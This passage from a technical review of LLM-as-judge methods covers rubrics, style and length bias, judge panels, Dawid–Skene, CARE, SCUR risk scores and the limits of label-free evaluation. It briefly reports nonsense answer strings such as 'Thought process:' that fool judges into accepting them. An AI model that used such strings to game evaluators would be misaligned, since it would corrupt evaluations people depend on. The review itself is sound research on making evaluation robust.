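| Repeated vote | Judges at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, and the majority wins | 3 |
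| Combined | Uses the rubric and step-by-step analysis in one prompt, in both orders | 2 |

None of these needs human verdicts or worked examples. The other three are a panel of models from different companies, a prompt that includes a reference answer, and a larger combination of methods. A person has to write the reference answer unless a model does.

Soumik's rubric is looser than the one in SAGE. Its five criteria are the same for every question, and the judge chooses its verdict separately from its scores, so it could score A higher on all five and still pick B.

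The table shows how often each judge gave the same verdict as the human graders on MT-Bench, with ties as a possible verdict.

| Judge | Baseline | Rubric | Step by step | Swap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
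| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% |

With 20 comparisons against the baseline, one or two could look significant by luck. The Holm–Bonferroni correction guards against this by setting stricter thresholds for p-values. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the strategy had no effect. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on.

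Two gains clearly pass the threshold for statistical significance: the combined strategy raised Claude Sonnet 4 by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 7.5. The paper is inconsistent about whether Claude's 7.3-point gain from step-by-step analysis also passes, probably because Soumik used two statistical tests. That gain passes with the p-value from a regression (0.0009) but not with the p-value from McNemar's test (0.004), which uses only the pairs where one strategy was right and the other wrong.

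Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.7 points from swapping and Llama gained 4.5 from the combined strategy, but these two gains were significant only before the correction. No strategy significantly changed the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, though 400 pairs were only enough to reliably detect gains of about 4 to 5 points or more.

These results give little support to the rubric. On its own, it added an average of one point, and none of its gains were significant. The combined strategy makes three changes, and no condition combines the other two without the rubric, so the rubric's share of the gain is unknown.

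Some of the gain may come from changes in how the judges call ties. The human graders called 24% of the pairs ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called 4% ties at baseline and 16% with the combined strategy. Claude called almost exactly as many ties as the humans at baseline, but evidently often on the wrong pairs. The combined strategy halved its number of ties.

On LLMBar, the combined strategy lowered accuracy by 7.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.1 for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Llama. Part of the drop comes from recording disagreements as ties, which are never correct on LLMBar. But the rubric alone, with no swap, also lowered Llama's accuracy by 8.0 points, though that drop isn't significant after the correction. Criteria such as completeness and clarity may lead judges to favor LLMBar's wrong answers, which have surface appeal. Step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy by 13.0 points and didn't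 lower any judge's accuracy.

Soumik's main result is that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, can outperform stronger ones with the right strategy. It leads Claude with the same strategy by 1.5 points, or six pairs out of 400, so the two are better described as roughly equal. But Gemini does cost much less, at about $0.001 per comparison instead of $0.015.

The paper recommends different strategies for different judges, based on human verdicts. A team with another judge can't assume that the same strategy will work. Soumik suggests step-by-step analysis as the default.

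### Formatting and position

Soumik tested for bias using pairs of answers that a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts favoring one kind of answer minus the share favoring the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always prefers the first kind.

Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge. Style bias here means a preference for Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold text) over plain prose with the same content. It was much larger, at 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. The style bias figures average over both presentation orders, so position can't explain them.

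The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because the position test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. Order matters more when the answers differ. Norman and colleagues found that, on MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured one position 12.5 percentage points above an even split.

A preference for formatting might also be reasonable if it makes an answer easier to read. To check, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% for GPT-4o. Two people are too few to establish what readers want, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Still, Gemini's strong preference for Markdown doesn't match their near-indifference.

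The bias was strongest on technical questions. Claude preferred the Markdown version every time on maths and factual questions, but had no overall preference for creative writing.

Prompting reduced style bias only partly. Step-by-step analysis lowered it from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but the combined strategy lowered Gemini's only to 0.74 and raised Claude's to 0.73. Soumik therefore recommends converting both answers to the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. The study tested neither, but conversion removes the formatting cue and needs no labels. It would be a mistake only where the format is part of the task, such as when the user asked for a table.

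### Why two studies disagree about length

Soumik found a clear preference for longer answers in some judges, while Norman and colleagues found almost none in any of their 21. Both studies included the same five judges:

| Judge | Soumik: bias, baseline | Soumik: bias, combined | Norman and colleagues: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0.0025 |
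| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 0.0035 |

The two studies measured different things. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts, then counted how often each judge preferred the longer version. Norman and colleagues took ordinary answer pairs from MT-Bench and correlated the difference in length with each judge's verdict. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini.

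In ordinary pairs, the longer answer may be padded, or it may cover more of the question. In another of Soumik's tests, the judges compared 25 full answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length, and preferred the full one 88% to 100% of the time. The padded pairs are designed to separate this sensible preference from a bias toward length, which a correlation can't do.

But dilution alone doesn't easily explain correlations so close to zero. Suppose length differences are all about the same size, and length decides one pair in five, with a bias of 0.4 on those pairs and no effect on the rest. The correlation would then be around 0.08, several times higher than any in the study. Something else on MT-Bench may have counted against longer answers. The calculation may also contain a mistake. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and failing to reverse the length difference along with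 the order would cancel out almost any correlation.

Soumik's figures also have weaknesses. With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as high as 0.14, so the results for Claude and GPT-4o are compatible with no bias, and the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline. In 16 of the pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so preferring the longer answer there didn't mean preferring padding. The bias in Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro is still large enough to take seriously.

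Norman and colleagues conclude that tests of LLM judges no longer need to emphasise verbosity bias under standard pairwise prompts, though they warn against generalising to other prompts or tasks. The table supports the warning. The combined strategy, which brought the largest gains on MT-Bench, moved four of the five judges further toward longer answers. Step-by-step analysis alone moved GPT-4o almost as far as the combined strategy did, to +0.26, so the rubric probably isn't the main cause. A team that changes its prompt should therefore retest its judge on a few padded pairs.

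### When a rubric fixes a mistake in place

A judge can write its rubric from the question alone. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses this procedure, which requires no reference verdicts, as a baseline. The prompt tells the judge to identify the task and its constraints, sketch what a strong answer would cover, and write four to seven questions that it can check separately. In a second call, the judge applies the questions to both answers.

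The sketch can introduce a mistake. In the earlier example about book prices, GPT-4 accepted a total of $295 when the right total was $280. Suppose it had first written the criterion "Does the answer give a total of $295?" It would have rejected every correct answer, in both orders and on every run. Without a rubric, the judge might have given inconsistent verdicts on some pairs, and a swap test could have exposed the problem.

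A rubric can also reward the wrong thing without containing a false statement. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) compares human and model-written rubrics for grading students' short answers. On one science task, the human rubric focused on how many scientific questions a student asked and whether they varied. The model's rubric emphasised depth of understanding and particular biological concepts, which are plausible criteria but not what the teachers were grading. Replacing human rubrics with generated ones did not consistently preserve performance.

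*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a test on 1,147 hard comparisons in which human-written rubrics raised accuracy by an average of 27% over model-written ones. According to the survey, extra computation when the judge runs doesn't close this gap, and a poor rubric can be worse than none.

*RubricRAG* (2026) found that human rubrics written for a specific question helped judges more than coarser rubrics or none. Rubrics that models wrote unaided were sensible but generic, which fits the small effect of Soumik's five general criteria. Showing the model human rubrics for similar questions brought its own rubrics closer to human ones and helped judges prefer good answers.

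That remedy needs text written by people but doesn't need people to judge answers, so it still requires no human labels. *RubricHub* (2026) sorts existing methods by whether their criteria come from a model, documents written by people, or people's preferences between answers. Only methods of the last kind require human labels.

*R2-Write* (2026) offers more favourable evidence for model-written rubrics. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote rubrics for 100 creative writing and report tasks, and three other models applied them. Human experts agreed with 90.3% of the resulting evaluations. But the experts saw each judge's scores and reasoning before deciding whether they agreed, which makes agreement easier to reach than if they had scored the answers independently. Each case also had only one answer, so the test doesn't show whether the rubrics could separate two answers of similar quality.

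*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) optimised rubrics to detect where human-written papers were better than a model's, and found that the quality of the judge mattered as much as the rubric. The optimised rubrics did carry over between two strong judges, GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1.

In SAGE's rubric test, the judge wrote only one rubric per question, so the test's IPI doesn't include any change in the verdicts that a second rubric would have caused. A team can measure this without labels by having the judge write several rubrics for the same question and comparing the winners. If the winner changes, the result depends on a choice of criteria that somebody should make deliberately. Even if the winner stays the same, the rubrics may share a mistake. GER-Eval, a test that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites, found that rubrics from one model tend to be consistent with one another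 but differ considerably from those of other models, so using rubrics from several models would be a stricter check.

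## The case for panels and label-free risk scores

A model tends to repeat its own mistakes, in verdicts as well as rubrics, but a different model may not make them. This is why people use a *panel*, which combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. The reasoning dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if equally good voters are right more often than not and make their errors independently, a majority is right more often than a single voter. The majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

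Suppose three judges each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of pairs and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. Nine such judges would reach 98%.

A panel of small models can also cost less than one strong judge. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes an early panel called PoLL, in which three models with 7 to 35 billion parameters came closer to human ratings than GPT-4 did, at about a seventh of the cost.

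### Measuring accuracy from agreement alone

If errors are independent, it is even possible to work out how accurate the judges are without an answer key. Two judges agree on a two-way verdict when both are right or both are wrong. If each has accuracy p, they agree on this share of pairs:

q = p² + (1 − p)²

For judges that are 80% accurate, q is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2q − 1)) / 2

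So someone who knows only that the judges agree 68% of the time can calculate their accuracy as (1 + √0.36) / 2, which is 0.80. The negative square root gives 0.20, and judges with that accuracy would also agree on 68% of pairs. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so the method has to assume that the judges are better than chance.

With three judges, the accuracies can differ. Let e be twice a judge's accuracy minus one, so that e is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. For judges 1 and 2, 2q₁₂ − 1 equals e₁ × e₂, and the three pairs together give:

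e₁ = √[(2q₁₂ − 1)(2q₁₃ − 1) / (2q₂₃ − 1)]

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then e₁ is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24), or 0.8, so judge 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for judges 2 and 3.

Shared errors inflate this estimate. Suppose the judges are still 80% accurate, but any two of them are wrong together on 12% of pairs instead of 4%, perhaps because they are all biased toward polished answers. Both are then right on 72% of pairs, so they agree on 84%. The formula returns (1 + √0.68) / 2, or 91%, which is 11 points above their true accuracy. In the extreme case, three copies of one model at temperature 0 would agree every time, and the formula would return 100%.

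Independent judges that are 91% accurate would agree 84% of the time, and so would these judges with their shared preferences. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which kind we have.

### Dawid–Skene

The general version of this idea is the Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979. It drops the assumption that a judge is equally accurate whichever verdict is correct, and it can handle more than two possible verdicts. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, describe how to fit it to a panel:

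1. For each pair of answers, take the share of judges that voted for A as a first guess at the probability that A is better.
2. Treat these guesses as if they were the truth and estimate each judge's confusion matrix, a table of how often it returns each verdict when A is better and when B is better.
3. Use the confusion matrices to recalculate the probability that A is better for each pair, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

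A judge that often sides with the apparent truth gains weight, and it can end up overruling a majority. Suppose one judge turns out to be 90% accurate and two others 60%. If the first picks A and the others pick B, the odds in favour of A (assuming even odds at the start) are:

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

That makes A 80% likely to be better, although it lost the vote two to one.

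The model still assumes that judges err independently given the correct verdict. If several judges share a bias, the model treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and gives them more weight. This can make it less accurate than a majority vote. On two of the six datasets in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, Dawid–Skene's accuracy was 15 percentage points lower.

### Nine judges, about two votes

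*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) measured how independent real judges are, using nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For most of the test, the judges classified pairs of sentences instead of grading answers, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This task is useful because 100 people had already labelled every item, which gave a solid majority verdict to compare the judges with.

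Kohli recorded which of 1,000 items each judge got wrong and correlated these records for all 36 pairs of judges. The mean correlation was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics, the Kish effective sample size, converts this into a number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Here k is the number of judges and r is the mean correlation. The average of the nine votes is about as noisy as the average of 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges barely helps, because the effective number of votes, n, cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2.56. The first five judges already provide 1.96.

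A correlation of this size would also make the agreement formula overestimate accuracy. Judges that are 80% accurate with an error correlation of 0.391 would agree on 80.5% of pairs, and the formula would give their accuracy as 89%.

Kohli repeated the test on three more datasets. One is AlphaNLI, where the task is to pick the likelier of two hypotheses. Another is RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two chatbot answers, so it is the closest to a judge's usual work.

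| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the main test's items, and they were right on 90.9% of these. About 1 in 11 unanimous verdicts was therefore wrong, compared with about 1 in 5,000 if the judges' errors had been independent. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other items.

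Item difficulty, measured by how much people disagree, explains little of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. However, the items that divide people may not be the ones that confuse a language model. Some of the errors are also debatable. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, 36 of which came from the third of the test on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the human graders had given the same "wrong" verdict as the panel. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes.

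Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. Their error correlation averaged 0.39, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly lowered the panel's effective votes, to 1.94, and its accuracy, to 69.2%. These models are now well behind the best ones, and newer models could be more or less alike.

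### Panel or best judge?

Choosing a single good judge, the option that seems best in the table, requires labels. A judge's reputation from another task isn't enough, because the most accurate judge was Qwen3-32B on the main test but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench.

A team without labels can only pick a single judge blindly, so the fair comparison for the panel is the average judge. On the main test, the panel's accuracy was 72.0%, 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5%. This advantage disappears when a team has enough labels to identify the best judge.

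Kohli recommends that teams calculate the effective votes of any panel they use and treat the panel's results with caution if that number is less than half the number of judges. This is sensible, but the calculation needs labels, because it starts from a list of each judge's errors. Agreement between judges can't replace that list, because accurate judges also agree with each other.

Kohli's panel gained little from more sophisticated ways of combining votes. Dawid–Skene scored 1.3 points lower than majority vote on the main test, 0.8 higher on AlphaNLI and almost the same on the other two. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy, which requires labels, added at most 0.2 points.

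### Modelling what the judges share

If most judges on a panel favor long answers, a majority vote will favor them too. Zhao and colleagues designed CARE (Confounder-Aware Aggregation for Reliable Evaluation) to separate such shared biases from answer quality. They presented it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

For numerical scores, CARE starts from the precision matrix of the judges' scores. This is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and it contains the links between judges that remain after accounting for all the others. CARE splits it into two parts:

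Θ = S − L

S contains direct links between a few judges. L contains the effects of hidden causes that influence many judges, such as quality, length and style. The version of CARE called CARE-SVD takes the strongest hidden cause in L as quality and treats the rest as biases. It then weights each judge by how closely that judge's scores follow quality.

A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles yes-or-no verdicts and pairwise comparisons. It sorts the judges into three groups that should be independent of one another once quality and one shared bias are known. The three groups then replace the three judges in the agreement formula, but the model has four hidden states (good or bad, with or without the bias) instead of two.

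CARE's weak point is the step that labels one of the hidden causes "quality", because nothing in the scores shows which cause that is. If the judges respond more strongly to length than to correctness, CARE will label length as quality and correctness as a bias. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest checking against a small set of human ratings, or choosing the hidden cause that affects the judges most evenly. The second option needs no labels, but a bias that all the judges share would also pass that check.

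In the experiments, the assumption seems to have held often enough to be useful. The panels had 11 to 20 small judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters each. This is their accuracy on six datasets of preferences and toxicity ratings:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
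| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat majority vote on all six datasets and every older method on five. The exception was PKU's safety question, where a crowdsourcing model called MACE reached 73.5%. CARE-SVD did worse than majority vote on three datasets. The claim that CARE was best on five of the six is based on the better version for each dataset, which a team without labels couldn't pick, but it also holds for CARE-Tensor alone.

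On numerical scores, CARE reduced error by a mean of 15% compared with averaging the judges' scores, with reductions ranging from 5% to 33% across six datasets. The headline figure that Zhao and colleagues report, a reduction of up to 26.8%, is higher than this mean because it compares CARE with majority vote on a dataset of ratings from 0 to 10. Averaging is the more natural method for such ratings, and compared with it, CARE reduced error on that dataset by 9%.

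CARE also helped against nonsense answers that exploit judges. When an answer consisted only of "Thought process:", majority vote accepted it as correct 67% of the time and CARE-Tensor never did. But CARE-Tensor still accepted the nonsense 37% to 50% of the time with four of the six strings the researchers tried.

Kohli argues, without testing it, that CARE can't escape the limit of about two effective votes because judges from the same company are hardly more alike than judges from different ones. That would be a problem for a method that groups judges by company, but CARE doesn't group them that way. The Kish formula also assumes that every judge gets the same weight. When Kohli used labels to choose weights that accounted for the correlations, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench but fell from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI. So unequal weights can recover some of the accuracy lost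 to correlated errors, but they can also reduce accuracy.

On Chatbot Arena, even the better version of CARE was right only 58% of the time, not far above a coin flip, so combining weak judges well does not remove the need for better ones.

### Panels and debates in SAGE

Feng and colleagues tested two panels for consistency, using SAGE's measures of order instability (IPI) and ranking violations (TOV). One panel combined Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The other combined three weaker judges: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1.

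| Panel | Measure | Best member, easy set | Panel, easy set | Best member, hard set | Panel, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | IPI | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| Stronger | TOV | 1.091 | 1.022 | 4.079 | 3.897 |
| Weaker | IPI | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.415 | 0.400 |
| Weaker | TOV | 2.091 | 1.769 | 6.571 | 6.448 |

Both panels beat their best member on every measure, but not by much. The largest gain was 15%, for the weaker panel on the easy set. On the hard set, no gain was above 5%, and the stronger panel's improvement in IPI was hardly larger than the variation between repeat runs of a single judge. For consistent verdicts on close pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone is a better choice than the weaker panel because its IPI is far lower.

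In a debate, the judges read one another's arguments before they decide. Feng and colleagues tested a debate system called ChatEval, in which three copies of one model play a critic, a psychologist and a scientist and discuss the two answers over two rounds. These are the IPI results:

| Model | Single judge, easy set | Debate, easy set | Single judge, hard set | Debate, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
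| Qwen3-4B | 0.129 | 0.334 | 0.386 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.180 | 0.261 | 0.649 | 0.518 |

Debate performed poorly in three of the four comparisons, and changing the number of rounds, the roles or the speaking order didn't fix this. In the fourth, debate lowered Qwen3-30B's instability by 20%, but the text describes debate as a failure without discussing this result.

That one success, however, came against a weak baseline. The single-judge figures match SAGE's runs without explanations, and with explanations Qwen3-30B's IPI on the hard set was only 0.413. The debate therefore did better than a single judge without explanations but worse than one with them, and it used several times as much compute.

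Condorcet's argument implies that debate can cause problems, because judges that read one another's arguments are no longer independent. In one transcript from the study, three agents compared two answers about tektites, the glassy stones that meteorite impacts produce. The first agent falsely claimed that the Chicxulub impact, the one linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs, had produced none. It presented this as settled science and rejected the better answer because of it. The other two agreed at once and added reasons of their own, and by the second round all three had endorsed the error. Feng and colleagues give only two such transcripts, which is too few to show how often this happens.

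### A risk score for each verdict

Even a panel with a known overall accuracy will be much more reliable on some pairs than on others. Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk (SCUR), a method Ba and colleagues released in October 2026, therefore keeps the panel's verdict and estimates the risk that it is wrong. SCUR needs verdict probabilities from every judge, preferably under several conditions, such as with the answers in both orders or with stricter instructions.

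SCUR starts with a model of the judges. Let p be the probability that judge j gives to answer A on pair i under condition c. Then:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise

The term q_i is the panel's shared preference on that pair, a_j is how strongly judge j follows it, and b_j is the judge's general lean toward A. For a change of condition, δ_c is the effect on the whole panel and κ_jc is the extra effect on judge j. When the condition is a swap of the answers, δ_c mostly captures position bias. None of these terms represents the correct verdict, so the shared preference q_i can be wrong.

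Ba and colleagues fit the model on half of the data. For each new pair, they then predict each judge's probability from the responses of the other judges alone, so that no judge's response counts as evidence for itself. They calculate three signals:

- *Preference uncertainty* (U) is the entropy of the panel's average predicted probability. It is highest when the average is 50%.
- *Measurement cross-entropy* (C) is how poorly the predictions fit the judges' actual probabilities. If a judge gives A 90% and the others imply 90%, its contribution is 0.33. If the others imply 20%, it is 1.47.
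- *Perturbation sensitivity* (S) is how much the probabilities would move if the order or the instructions changed.

For the third signal, S, SCUR takes the typical effect of a swap from the fitted model and applies it to the pair's estimated preference. S is therefore highest when the panel's preference is so slight that ordinary position bias could have produced it. SCUR doesn't count how many judges changed their verdict on this particular pair after a swap. The verdicts from the swapped order matter only because they help to estimate the panel's preference.

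To put the signals on one scale, SCUR converts each into a percentile, the share of pairs in an unlabelled reference set with an equal or lower value. It combines the percentiles like this:

SCUR = 1 − [(1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)]^(1/3)

For percentiles of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.04. Its cube root is 0.34, so the score is 0.66. This is slightly above the average of 0.63 because the formula gives extra weight to high percentiles. A single extreme signal can determine the score. In one example from Chatbot Arena, every judge voted for A, but the human verdict was B. The first two percentiles were an unremarkable 0.65 and 0.48, and the third was almost exactly 1, which pushed the score to 0.97.

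The score ranks verdicts by risk but doesn't estimate the probability that a verdict is wrong, so a score of 0.66 doesn't mean a 66% chance of error. The method also doesn't provide a threshold for separating safe verdicts from risky ones. Methods that use labelled examples to decide which verdicts to send to people can set one.

### How well SCUR finds errors

On Chatbot Arena, a panel of 17 judges disagreed with the human verdict on 34.3% of pairs, but on only 19.5% of the half that SCUR rated safer. This implies that the panel disagreed on about 49% of the riskier half, where it was about as accurate as a coin flip. Some errors would remain under any risk score, because two users can reasonably prefer different answers.

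Much simpler scores achieve most of this. Ba and colleagues compared SCUR with four of them, such as the entropy of the panel's average probability, which takes one line of code. The table shows the error rate in the safer half of each test set, using the best of the four simple scores for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Test items | Error, all items | Safer half, best simple score | Safer half, SCUR |
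|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 3,465 | 34.3% | 22.2% | 19.5% |
| MMLU | 5,617 | 23.0% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
| HaluEval | 4,000 | 19.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 83 | 37.1% | 26.5% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 40 | 21.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |

SCUR came first on all five benchmarks, but its leads on LLMEval² and LLMBar are almost no evidence that it is better. The safer half of LLMEval² contains 20 items, so one verdict changes the error rate by five percentage points. SCUR's lead there was a fifth of a verdict, averaged over five random splits of the data. On LLMBar, its lead was about one verdict.

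The large benchmarks are more convincing, though SCUR had an advantage on Chatbot Arena because it used the judges' responses in both orders, while the simple scores used only the original order. MMLU (exam questions) and HaluEval (spotting made-up facts) had no swapped responses, so SCUR ran without its third signal. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. SCUR's AUROC was 0.022 higher than the best simple score's on Chatbot Arena, but only 0.007 higher on MMLU and 0.004 higher on HaluEval.

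A fairer baseline would average each judge's probabilities over both answer orders, as TrustJudge does, and use the entropy of the result. Averaging might also correct some of the wrong verdicts instead of only flagging them. The 34.3% error rate comes from a vote in one answer order, so it includes mistakes that position bias alone caused.

SCUR seems to work with other ways of combining votes. Ba and colleagues tried it with five, including Dawid–Skene and CARE. Keeping only the safer 80% of verdicts raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points, and keeping only the safer half raised it by 12.2.

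### Errors on which the judges agree

The most dangerous errors are those that a panel makes almost unanimously, because nobody has a reason to check them. Counting votes can't find them. To test whether SCUR can, Ba and colleagues compared only items with exactly the same voting pattern, such as a four-to-one split with the same judge dissenting. A score that uses only the votes has an AUROC of 0.5 in this test because it gives all these items the same value. SCUR's average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the best simple score.

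On Chatbot Arena, SCUR's AUROC was 0.68 for confident verdicts, those where the judges' average probability for one answer was at least 80%. The best simple score reached 0.60. SCUR therefore rated a wrong confident verdict as riskier than a right one about two times in three. That is good enough to decide which verdicts a person should check first, but many confident errors would still go unchecked. On LLMBar, whose wrong answers have surface appeal, SCUR's AUROC for confident verdicts was 0.54, hardly better than guessing, although the test set is very small.

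SCUR can detect an error only if the error affects the judges' probabilities in a way its signals pick up. Suppose all the judges strongly prefer a padded answer, whichever order the answers appear in and whatever instructions the judges receive. The panel's preference is clear, the judges predict one another well, and no typical change of condition would reverse the result. All three signals are therefore low, and SCUR rates the verdict as safe. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when judges share a bias.

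## The case for keeping some human labels

When every judge on a panel shares a bias, their errors may not show up in the votes, the probabilities or the disagreements. People who want to keep some human labels argue that a better statistic can't solve this, because the verdicts don't contain enough information to tell a good judge from a bad one.

### Reversing every verdict

Take a judge that picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, and a second judge that always picks the answer the first one rejects. The second judge is right only 20% of the time, yet the two look equally coherent:

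- IPI is the same, because a preference that survives a swap also survives it in reverse.
- TOV and NTR are the same, because a ranking turned upside down is still a ranking, and a loop is still a loop.
- CR is the same if the second judge also reverses its scores, so that a 5 becomes a 1.
- The entropy of the verdict probabilities is the same, because the probabilities for A and B only trade places.

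So none of these measures can show which judge we have. We have to either check some of its verdicts against human ones or assume that it is right more often than wrong, which is also the assumption behind discarding the negative square root in the panel formulas.

A capable model is unlikely to prefer worse answers across the board, and five labelled pairs would be nearly enough to check. A judge with 80% accuracy gets at least three of five random pairs right 94% of the time. The more realistic danger is a judge that is wrong only on certain pairs, such as those where the worse answer is longer. Such a judge can still rank every set of answers without contradicting itself.

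A different team from the one that proposed SWIM, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved an exact version of this. A common way to remove a bias is to add a term for it to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ]))

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is a feature such as length, c is the feature's effect on the judge's verdict, and κ is the advantage of coming first. If we add δx to each answer's θ and subtract δ from c, every probability stays the same. We can therefore learn only the sum θ + cx from the verdicts.

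Suppose a judge's score for an answer is its quality plus any bonus for length, and a short answer scores 2 while a long one scores 3. The long answer may be one point better, with no bonus for length, or it may be one point worse, with a two-point bonus. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so collecting more verdicts can't show which is right. On 48 real sets of verdicts, changing the assumed size of the bias made no difference to how well the model fitted, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Position bias is different because we can show the judge the same pair in both orders, which is why swap tests work without labels.

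A "debiased" score from such a model therefore depends on an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. When the researchers built answers for which this was true, the correction raised Llama-3.1-8B's success at finding the best five of 30 answers from 50% to 82%. But on SummEval, where longer summaries tended to be better, a length correction lowered success from 52% to 43%.

Xu and colleagues also found a way to measure c directly without labels. They wrote the same content twice, once tersely and once with empty elaboration, and measured the judge's preference between the two versions. But this method assumes the two versions are equally good, and it detects only a bias that someone thought to test for.

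### Why a judge can at best halve the labels

A partial reversal can also happen with an ordinary judge when the models it grades are better than it is. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a judge that uses its own answers to yes-or-no questions as the answer key. Suppose the judge is right on 84 of 100 questions. Models X and Y both get those 84 right, and X gets 6 more right while Y gets 12 more. The judge marks only these extra correct answers wrong, so X scores 94 and Y scores 88, although Y is better.

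Real models don't improve so neatly, and most tests have more than two possible answers. When Llama 3 70B, which had 79% accuracy on MMLU, judged ten leading models on that benchmark, it scrambled their ranking but didn't fully reverse it.

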